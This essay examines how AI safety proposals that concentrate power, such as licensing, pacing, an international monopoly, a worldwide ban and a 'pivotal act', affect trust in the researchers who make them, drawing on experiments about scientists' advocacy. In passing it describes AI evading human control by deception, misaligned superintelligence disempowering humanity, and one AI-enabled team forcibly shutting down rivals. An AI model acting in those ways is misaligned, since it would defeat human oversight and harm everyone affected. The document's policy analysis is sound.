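# How power-concentrating AI safety proposals affect trust in the researchers who make them

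## The proposals, and what it means to trust the people who make them

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. These researchers include university academics, employees of AI companies and staff of non-profit institutes. Some of them, along with some heads of AI companies, have concluded that the world will be safe only if fewer people can build the most advanced systems as they please. Their plans range from government licences to a worldwide ban, and a few people have argued for one decisive act by whoever builds the technology first. These are power-concentrating proposals, meaning safety measures that would leave fewer people, firms or states able to decide how the world builds and uses advanced AI.

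Safety researchers can rarely order anyone to do anything, so their warnings and advice have effect only if other people believe them. A proposal that would shift power, perhaps towards its own author, gives people a reason to wonder about the author's motives. Whether that suspicion does real damage is an empirical question, and answering it requires specifying the proposal, the author and the kind of trust involved.

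### The fear, and the case for central control

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly, for general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control by deception. They argue that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and copies spread quickly.

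Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, raises a worse fear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, point out that a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. That process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability could permanently disempower humanity, and human extinction might follow as a side effect. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad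 outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The argument from danger to central control depends on competition. A developer that slows down alone expects a rival to overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, it would be perhaps a couple of years before others caught up. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) add in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting the finished model comes too late and somebody must be able to abort the training itself. If one careless developer can harm everyone and no developer can safely stop alone, it seems to follow that a single authority must watch them all.

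How far one accepts this argument depends on how irreversible one expects the harm to be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares today's frontier models to aeroplanes, which can kill many people but which governments can test and ground. He allows that future systems may look more like weaponisable nuclear material and may need harsher measures. People who share the fear of superintelligence can still disagree about policy. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that mildly different accounts of how AI might take over lead to substantively different policies, and calls the book's plans for monitoring chips draconian.

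### Five proposals

The most extreme of the five is the pivotal act, in which whoever first has powerful enough AI takes one decisive action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend), defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, according to the entry, researchers used it for good events that "upset the current gameboard". One example is using a limited AI to copy fifty researchers into software and running them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they could work on alignment without hurry. Curing cancer does not qualify, because the race to build dangerous AI would go on as before.

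In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch, himself an AI safety researcher, describes the more alarming version, in which a team with safe AI uses it to shut down all other projects forcibly, even if not violently. Critch knows a number of people who argue, sometimes jokingly and sometimes not, that this is the best or only way to reduce the risk of human extinction. He thinks their arguments fail and that the idea harms institutions that adopt it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions share the work of changing course, though this takes more coordination.

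Under a licensing regime, a developer needs an authority's permission to train or release a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for such a regime before Anderljung and colleagues set out how one might work. They compare a licence to release a model to the approval a new drug needs. They also see reasons to license development, since even before a model's release, thieves can steal it and its developer can use it internally. They would reserve licences for the riskiest activities. Amodei proposes a regime closer to aviation safety, in which outside testers would examine large models for four kinds of risk and the government could block a release.

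Pacing means slowing the growth of AI abilities by agreement among the leading developers, without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with outside evaluators inside each company and common limits on the rate of progress.

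In an international monopoly, only one international body may build the most advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues call theirs MAGIC. Member states would outlaw all training elsewhere above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and cloud-computing companies would block larger runs. MAGIC's scientists would work on machines cut off from the internet and could be imprisoned for breaking their secrecy agreements. *Taking control* (2023), a second statement of the plan, presents it as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge more frankly that openness conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could take part in the moratorium while few take part in the most advanced research.

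A worldwide ban would deny superintelligence to everyone, including a central body, at least for a time. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and training above the same 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval for training above 10²². Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. States would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with any other means they have to disrupt a project. The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list a single, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting it, so the ban might end in something close to MAGIC.

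Campaigners have asked for a ban in much simpler terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would lose the power to build or decide | Would the proposer gain? |
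|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The team that first has powerful enough AI | Every other developer, and every government | Greatly, if the proposer belongs to that team |
| Licensing regime | A national regulator | Developers without a licence, perhaps mostly small ones | Possibly, if the proposer works for an established company |
| Pacing | The leading companies, with government support | Companies outside the talks; the public, unless governments take part | Possibly: a leading company could keep its lead at less risk |
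| International monopoly | A body that member states run | All private developers, and states that do not join | Little commercially; researchers might find posts there |
| Worldwide ban | A council of states, at first the United States and China | Every developer of superintelligence, and states without a council seat | Not commercially; its advocates might gain influence |

A ban takes power from every developer, including those whose leaders warn of the danger, and the MIRI researchers proposing it have no rival product to protect. But it has to be enforced, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an obedient superintelligence. A weakness in this answer is that it compares the ban with a future in which somebody builds a superintelligence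 that obeys, which they think developers are not on track to do.

The worry about licensing is that large companies can comply more easily than newcomers, because they can spread the cost of tests and paperwork over a larger business. Anderljung and colleagues say that regulation can increase the power of established firms, and suggest subsidies for smaller ones. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by shutting out rivals. Anderljung's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. A note says that an employee's name on the paper does not mean the organisation endorses it, but a suspicious reader can still see these affiliations as some grounds for suspecting capture.

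The proposals divide differently when sorted by whose consent they need. A legislature has to pass a licensing law, and governments have to sign a treaty. Companies could agree on a pace among themselves, without the consent of everyone else it affects. Whoever carries out a pivotal act does so without asking for anyone's consent.

### Trust, support and legitimacy

A speaker's credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning an audience judges that speaker to be. An audience can rate a speaker highly on one of these qualities and poorly on another. For example, a listener may think that a researcher understands AI and sincerely believes their own warnings, but still suspect that ambition influenced the solution they chose.

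Support for a policy is also separate from trust in its advocates, as the case of Émile Torres shows. Torres, a philosopher, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable one would probably kill everyone. Yet in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres calls their book propaganda and accuses them of hiding its purpose, which Torres takes to be delaying superintelligence until it can serve a future of digital beings who replace humanity. The charge of concealment is weaker than it sounds, because part of Torres's evidence is a report in which MIRI itself said that it wants humanity to build such systems once it knows how to do so safely. Still, a poll that asked only about a ban would count Torres as a supporter and miss Torres's strong distrust of the ban's best-known advocates.

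Some critics judge a proposer's sincerity separately from the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says and finds his suggestions appealing in the abstract, but still would not let the AI industry shape its own regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse", but keeps part of the idea by proposing a structure for safety talks.

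Karpf withholds something close to legitimacy, which is acceptance by those subject to an authority that it has the right to decide. A government outside the council that Scher and colleagues propose could believe everything they write about superintelligence and still deny that Washington and Beijing have the right to decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects where power lies and can change the rules faster. These are reasons to expect the council to work, but they give an excluded state little reason to accept its right to rule.

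Distrust may also spread from one researcher to the whole field, so that a listener who dislikes one researcher's plan discounts another's experiment. Listeners may instead doubt that the danger is real because they dislike the proposed remedy. This reaction, called solution aversion, does not require them to think the researcher is dishonest. A survey that measured only belief in AI risk could not distinguish solution aversion from a loss of trust in the people who warn of that risk.

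### Whose trust, and in whom

Four audiences matter most. Members of the public can press for a policy or punish politicians who adopt it. Legislators have to decide whose technical advice to take. Other AI researchers can check a safety claim or refuse to work on it, and under a ban they would also be among the people inspectors watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Rival governments might sign a treaty even if they think very little of the researchers who drafted it. Scher and colleagues assume that China and the United States will not trust each other, and they rely on inspection to make up for it.

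The people these audiences judge also vary. Academics, company researchers, executives and campaigners all make proposals about AI safety, and some people belong to more than one of these groups. Jakub Pachocki, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, is both a researcher and a senior company figure, as OpenAI's chief scientist. The Future of Life Institute's statement drew signatories from well outside the field. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

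Much of the recent argument has been about executives, and evidence about them does not transfer automatically to academics. Karpf rests much of his case on Amodei's position at Anthropic, which is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, would benefit from every one of the proposals. None of that would apply to a professor with no stake in any AI company who proposed the same measures. The professor might still gain funding or influence with a government. People in the field call this sort of behaviour structural power-seeking, which means acting in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive. Suspicion can also spread by association, as when Karpf extends his doubts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, partly because AI safety is such a small world. But if the public came to trust Amodei less after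 he called for a slowdown, that alone could not show whether people objected to the slowdown or to hearing it from the head of a company that stood to profit.

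## Arguments for expecting trust to fall, or to rise

Karpf's doubts about Amodei rest largely on what Amodei stands to gain. Richard Ngo, who introduced the term structural power-seeking, expects people to view the whole AI safety community with similar suspicion, including members who have no company to promote. He gave his reasons in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a personal essay he published while working at OpenAI.

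### Why the world might push back

Ngo describes several ways in which the AI safety community increases its power. Its members try to raise a lot of money, gain influence inside governments and companies, control which values AI systems acquire, and keep some research and some models out of public hands. They also recruit students and favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants. Ngo does not conclude that they are selfish, or even that their strategies are mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But people who simply wanted power would behave in much the same way, so outsiders have little evidence for deciding whether to believe the stated motive.

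Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do. He gives three reasons. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power is an obvious way to bring those about. Many also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan. Finally, the movement is young and has concentrated on elites with similar motives. When a reader asked whether he could be sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power, Ngo replied that he could not, and that movements differ in too many ways for an easy comparison. His argument doesn't require the community to seek more power than other groups, only enough for others to notice.

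In the discussion that followed, Ngo argued that most proposals for regulating AI safety are structurally power-seeking because they would make safety people the judges of which models to allow. Another participant objected that somebody who asks the US government to act gains almost no power. Whether safety researchers would gain power depends largely on who would staff the regulator and write its tests, and they are obvious candidates.

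The next step in Ngo's argument is that the world defends itself against people who seem to be gaining power, whatever motives they state. Even when the arguments for a policy are good, people often look at its net effect on the balance of power. Ngo considers this a useful habit, because people who want power often invent the arguments afterwards. He lists five kinds of backlash that the community had already met:

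- strong public criticism of developers who did not release their models
- strong public criticism of centralised funding, such as billionaires' philanthropy
- press campaigns that treated AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- criticism from researchers in AI ethics, who asked whose values the systems would follow
- an "accelerationist" movement in favour of faster progress and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

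All five happened, but this does not show that power-seeking caused them. Some readers argued that attacks on open-source AI had turned the accelerationists, a group of anonymous Twitter users, into a political force by giving them an enemy. Others replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any policy that slowed it. Money may provoke a similar reaction. Leicht warns in *The Flood* (2026) that the new funds for AI safety politics will raise suspicion and galvanise opponents if they flow too narrowly and visibly.

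Finally, Ngo expects power-seeking strategies to become riskier as AI matters more. People who took AI seriously early could gain influence easily, because few others thought control of AI was worth fighting over. As that changes, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and early efforts to gain influence could then succeed enormously or fail badly. Ngo worries that reputational damage accumulates and entrenches both sides until they no longer listen to each other. He does not advise avoiding backlash no matter what, though, since bad publicity often does less harm than the effort to escape it.

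### Ngo's remedies, and his later criticism

One of Ngo's remedies is to work on legitimacy, by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. Such work looks much less like a bid for control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the related suggestion that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants. Ngo also wants the community to care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because the dangers will become plainer with time and capable officials can then respond sensibly.

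Ngo later added a point about attitude, which he thought might be the most important in practice. People who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Their attempts provoke resistance, which worries them and leads them to seek even more control. Ngo would rather they made contributions that help if the wider world cooperates. A pivotal act plainly does not fit this advice, though a licensing law with public tests and a right of appeal might.

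Ngo extended the argument to party politics in a follow-up talk, published in March 2025. He said that AI safety, after a first wave that worked out the ideas and a second that built organisations, was entering a third in which it acts on a scale that could affect whole countries. He argued that a bad law can do much more harm than a failed start-up, and offered environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as a warning. In his account, people who fear that AI will let any small group cause a catastrophe want central control, a view he associated with Democrats. He associated Republicans and Elon Musk with the wish to spread AI widely, which comes from the fear that it will let a few people rule everyone. If he is right, a power-concentrating proposal will reassure the first camp and alarm the second. Ngo wanted rules with checks and balances that both could trust, closer to a constitution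 than to an agency with a veto over new models, though he had no worked-out design.

By 2026 Ngo had become harsher. In *What just happened?*, a series of essays on the field's history, he argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful. He writes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power". Good motives don't answer this criticism, because it concerns the researchers' record. Ngo believes that they think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of comparable size.

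Some replies accept that power attracts resistance but still favor seeking more power. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) argues that preventing disaster takes far more political power than the community has, and that alerting the US government was probably not a mistake, because there are few other ways to restrain the least careful companies. *Pragmatisation the way forward* (2026) likewise recommends working with money and power over trying to reform the community's norms. If the danger is great enough, losing some trust may be acceptable. This argument concerns how much the loss matters, so Ngo could accept it and still forecast that trust will fall.

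### How observers infer motives

Several readers of Ngo's 2024 essay applied his reasoning to him. They could not observe his motives directly, so they asked who would gain from the essay, and pointed out that OpenAI, his employer, would probably benefit if the safety community had less influence. One of them did not believe that he had written the essay to help OpenAI, but suspected that his job and friendships had shaped his views.

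If a proposal would benefit the person making it, listeners may be able to explain it by self-interest alone, without assuming that the person believes in it. Self-interest doesn't explain a proposal that would leave the proposer worse off, so belief becomes the more likely reason. For example, a buyer learns very little from a car dealer's praise for a car, but can easily believe a dealer who advises against buying it.

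Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this reasoning exact. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident that a proposer is sincere. The listener also believes that sincere people would make a certain self-benefiting proposal 30% of the time, and self-interested people 60% of the time. After hearing the proposal, the listener's confidence should be:

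(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 33%

Now suppose the proposal would cost the proposer money or influence. Sincere people still make it 30% of the time, but self-interested people make it only 5% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.15 ÷ 0.175 ≈ 86%

Sincere people behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the listener expects self-interested people to make the same proposal. The fall also depends on how much the listener trusted the proposer beforehand. With the rates for the self-benefiting proposal, a listener who began at 90% would fall only to 82%, so a widely trusted professor could make it and still keep most of that trust. The fall is largest, about 17 percentage points, when the listener is roughly undecided about the proposer.

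The example assumes that everyone agrees on how much a proposal would harm its author's interests, but in practice people disagree about this. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. A slowdown might cost a leading developer money, so the statement could be read as going against Anthropic's own interests. But in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine, because he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The magazine noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just days before the statement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out this timing.

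ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, made a different objection in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic had committed itself to nothing. A company gives up very little by wishing for an option, so a self-interested company could do it almost as readily as a sincere one, and the wish should hardly change a careful listener's mind. A binding promise to stop would be much better evidence of sincerity.

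Ngo's defence mechanisms also apply when motives make no difference. If a listener thinks that sincere and self-interested people are equally likely to seek power, then by Bayes' rule the proposal does not change the listener's opinion of the proposer. The listener may still oppose it, because an honest person can hold too much power or be succeeded by someone less honest. Support for the proposal and the legitimacy of any authority it created would then fall, while trust in the proposer stayed the same.

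### The argument from candour

A researcher who feared this kind of suspicion might campaign for mild measures and keep quiet about drastic ones. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, attacked that choice in October 2023. They had met many people who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop, but who judged a stop infeasible and so endorsed weaker policies while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, and that doing it to keep one's influence is "lying for personal gain", so they see the moderation itself as a form of power-seeking.

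Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Many people in AI safety endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their belief that development should stop. Leahy and Gabe say that, as a result, others repeatedly told them their own call for a stop was a minority view.

One reader answered that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not misrepresent what they would prefer. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agrees that when people leave their beliefs unstated, honesty becomes harder for others, but thinks that words like "lying" and "cowardice" are inaccurate. After moving to Washington, she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government. The same disagreement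 appears in the comments on *What just happened?*, where one participant counts "don't strategically hide your views" among the rules any five-year-old knows. Another replies that people who value integrity still disagree about whether it forbids only false statements or also requires volunteering every important fact.

Even so, researchers who hide a drastic proposal run a particular risk. A listener who hears the proposal openly learns what the researcher wants, but one who discovers it was hidden learns that the researcher's other statements may be tactical too, perhaps including reports of experiments. It is uncertain how much trust is lost this way, because Leahy and Gabe describe their own frustrations and give no case in which an audience discovered the concealment and withdrew its trust.

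In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that a mild remedy can reduce trust even if nobody discovers anything. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares asks why people who really expected everyone to die would request annual reports. He writes that the mismatch looks "fishy" and that listeners notice it. Bayes' rule can represent this too, again with invented numbers. Say a listener is 50% confident that the people proposing the bill are sincere, and thinks that people who truly fear extinction would propose something so mild 10% of the time, while people using the fear for some other purpose would do so 40% of the time. The proposal then lowers the listener's confidence to 20%.

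In support, Soares cites two Republican politicians, Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares infers that politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture because its backers had not spoken plainly about extinction. A friend of his who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed, and Soares concedes that the episode doesn't show which of them is right. Vance's remark fits Ngo's argument at least as well, because someone who fears that a law will entrench large companies is thinking about the balance of power, and a stronger law with a more frightening preamble might alarm them further.

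Soares has some evidence from the reception of the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The friend who had helped with SB 1047 was surprised by how strong the endorsements were, but pointed out that even if plain speaking worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

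Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation. This is good evidence that a blunt message doesn't necessarily repel politicians. But it measures support for the campaign rather than trust in the campaigners, and no comparable group of lawmakers heard a milder version.

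Ngo and the advocates of candour both recommend informing the public. They disagree about how people will react when someone sincerely believes that AI safety requires a drastic concentration of power and says so. Ngo's argument implies that stating this belief will provoke resistance however honestly the speaker puts it, while Soares expects the speaker's honesty to persuade people.

### Polarisation whatever the strategy

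Both sides assume that safety researchers can do much to shape how others see them. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay on LessWrong, the discussion site where he posted it, thinks they have far less control. The reviewer does not dispute Ngo's facts but gives the essay a score of zero because, in the reviewer's view, Ngo and many of his readers greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue.

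The reviewer's reason is that any issue that becomes prominent enough will split the parties, because Americans' party allegiance has become tied to much else in their social lives and the country lacks voting systems, such as proportional representation, that might soften the division. Voters who take cues from their party on whom to trust don't need to weigh a researcher's motives or read the proposal. Safety advocates need public attention to pass laws, but that attention also divides the public. One person who holds this view recommends keeping AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and passing bills while few voters care, which is nearly the opposite of what Soares advises. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* gives a similar warning in its subtitle, "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

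The argument concerns only the United States, as the reviewer admits, so we cannot use it to predict how a Chinese official or a British lawmaker would react. Even if a split is inevitable, its size may depend on the proposal. A researcher who proposes that a particular administration should control AI could well lose more of the other party's trust than one who proposes independent inspectors.

### Where the predictions differ

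Each argument leads one to expect a different pattern of trust.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against power-seeking (Ngo) | The more a proposal concentrates power, the more resistance its author meets, even if the author gains nothing | Audiences react alike to centralising and decentralising proposals that are equally strict |
| Inference from motives | An author who stands to gain loses trust, and one who stands to lose gains it | The author's stake makes no difference to trust |
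| Candour (Leahy and Gabe; Soares) | Someone who warns of extinction is trusted more when proposing a drastic remedy than a mild one, and discovered concealment costs the most | The same warning earns more trust with a mild remedy |
| Polarisation (Ngo's reviewer) | As AI becomes prominent, trust divides by party, whatever researchers propose | AI becomes prominent and the parties' trust in researchers stays close together |

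A non-profit's proposal for a worldwide ban is a good test of these arguments against each other, because it would concentrate enforcement power without bringing its authors commercial gain. Ngo would expect resistance, whereas someone reasoning only from motives or candour would expect people to trust the authors. A company's request for licences is a much weaker test, since Ngo's argument and the inference from motives both predict distrust. To test for polarisation, pollsters would need to repeat the same questions as AI becomes more prominent and report the answers by party, since a rise in trust among Democrats and an equal fall among Republicans could leave the national average unchanged.

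## Experiments on scientists who argue for a policy

A real scientist who proposes a policy has an employer, a reputation and often a party, so it is hard to tell how much of the public's reaction is due to the proposal. In an experiment, researchers can hold everything else fixed. They invent a scientist, write several versions of a statement, randomly assign each participant one version, and ask how credible the scientist seems. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the versions must be the cause. Most of these experiments concern climate, health or the environment, where many scientists fear losing credibility if they take sides.

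### Does advocacy itself do harm?

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults (1,235, according to IFLScience) a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Each participant also saw one of six Facebook posts in which Wilson promoted an interview. Some posts only gave information, for example that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying which, or backed a particular policy. One of the team reports in The Conversation that readers found Wilson as credible when he called for action as when he described new evidence. Arguing for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants did not noticeably reduce his credibility either. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants, and Eos reports that the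 drop was slight. Ratings of scientists in general barely changed.

A government limit on coal emissions restricts companies, while building nuclear plants restricts nobody. If readers had punished Wilson for wanting more state control, the coal post should have hurt him more than the nuclear post did. They seem to have reacted to nuclear power itself, which many of them disliked.

Kotcher's team tested advocacy under mild conditions. Readers saw a short post about an interview, not the interview itself, nobody argued back, and no statements were openly partisan. Conservatives rated Wilson lower than other readers did whether or not he advocated anything, so silence about policy would not have won them over. Climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study in his commentary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned that scientists should not treat it as permission to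 say anything they like.

In the Netherlands, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) tested stronger advocacy on a less controversial subject in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. They gave 996 adults an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he was a "science arbiter", who answered a question with facts alone. In the other he was an "issue advocate", who also told everyone to remove their tiles. The advocate scored about 5.3 out of 7 for credibility and the arbiter about 5.1. If the two versions were equally credible, a gap at least that large would appear in about 1 in 200 such experiments.

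The advocate gained most on sensitivity and concern for society, but he also mentioned that he had taken up the tiles in his own garden, and readers may have been rewarding him for that. Readers who worried little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the arbiter, while those who worried a lot tended to find him more credible. This effect was small, but it appeared even on a topic that van Sebille and colleagues had chosen for being uncontroversial. The advocate suggested financial help for gardeners, which would not force anyone to do anything.

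### When the measure is compulsory

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment that tested the policies closest to a licence or a ban. In October and November 2015, the researchers recruited 2,453 American adults from an online panel, with quotas to match the population on gender, age and education. Each person read an extract from a USA Today op-ed by Dr Dave Wilson, who was presented as an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each topic, one version only described the danger, another added a mild measure, and a third added a controversial measure instead.

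For flu, the information-only version said that the illness was more dangerous and costly than people had believed, and mentioned pneumonia and premature death. The mild version added a call for a law requiring restaurants and public buildings to post signs about hand-washing. The controversial version instead called for a law requiring all Americans to get a yearly flu shot. Apart from the proposed law, these two versions had the same wording, and both called the action simple and inexpensive.

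Readers then rated Wilson on nine qualities, such as expertise, honesty and care for society, and Beall and colleagues averaged the ratings into one credibility score from 1 to 8. The mean score was 5.77, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.42. The questionnaire mistakenly showed eight buttons but numbered them only from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same scale, so the error is unlikely to explain differences between versions.

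Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*, replaced some of the original results after finding errors in their cleaned data. Every statistically significant effect remained significant, but some figures changed, and the one for the controversial marijuana measure switched sign. The table below shows the corrected effects, the differences between them (calculated by subtraction), and readers' ratings of how controversial the stronger measure was.

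| Topic | Mild measure, compared with information only | Controversial measure, compared with information only | Controversial minus mild | Controversy of the stronger measure (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 (significant) | −0.60 | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.30 (significant) | −0.01 | −0.31 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 (significant) | +0.26 (significant) | −0.02 | 3.20 |

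Arguing for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rating from readers of that version was at about the 39th percentile of ratings from the information-only readers. That is a real loss, but a typical score would still be well above the middle of the scale. Arguing for the controversial severe-weather measure, a restriction on coastal development, raised his credibility by 0.26.

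There was no significant loss for marijuana or climate change, but a real loss could have gone undetected. Only about 200 people read each version, so each estimate has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point. The marijuana result is compatible with a loss as large as the one for flu.

The comparison with the mild measure also matters, because a researcher who has decided to recommend something must still choose how much to ask for. The more controversial the stronger measure, the more a scientist lost by recommending it instead of the mild one, and this held across all four topics. However, four topics would line up this way by chance one time in 24, and the pattern does not hold when the topics are ranked by how much more controversial the stronger measure was than the mild one. Beall and colleagues think the topic and the particular measure mattered more than controversy itself.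 They point out that a vaccine mandate applies to everyone's body, whereas most people own no land by the sea.

Wilson's readers did not show the distrust that Nate Soares claims people feel toward someone who pairs a grave warning with a modest remedy. Recommending the mild measure never significantly lowered his score, and on every topic he scored at least as well with it as with the stronger one. But hand-washing signs are a fairly sensible response to flu, and Soares's argument is about a far larger gap between danger and remedy, which Beall and colleagues did not test.

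### How the flu mandate cost credibility

Beall and colleagues also asked readers to rate six possible motives for Wilson's op-ed, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They then used mediation analysis to estimate, for each motive, how much of the change in credibility came through readers' beliefs about that motive. This method multiplies how far the flu mandate shifted belief in the motive by how much credibility differed with each point of that belief.

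Take the belief that Wilson wished to serve the public. The mandate lowered it by 0.37 points, and each point was worth 0.34 points of credibility:

−0.37 × 0.34 ≈ −0.13

The same multiplication for all six motives gives:

| Wilson's supposed motive | Change after the mandate | Credibility per point | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| To serve the public | −0.37 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| To inform the public | −0.68 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
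| To persuade people to act | +0.50 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| His evaluation of the evidence | −0.12 | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Personal promotion | +0.31 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| His political views | +0.54 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Of the six effects, only those through serving, informing and persuading were statistically significant. All six add up to about −0.20, roughly half of the total loss of 0.38. Something else accounts for the rest, perhaps that some readers thought the mandate was a bad idea that a competent expert would not have proposed.

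The mandate made readers noticeably more likely to think that Wilson was promoting his political views, but this barely affected his credibility. His credibility fell because readers thought he cared less about the public. The impression that he wanted to persuade them helped slightly. The severe-weather measure, a coastal restriction, had the opposite effect on how much he seemed to care. Its readers rated his desire to serve the public 0.35 points higher, which added about 0.08 to his credibility. If these results carry over to AI, researchers who ask for strict controls would lose more credibility by seeming indifferent to the people bound by those controls than by seeming political.

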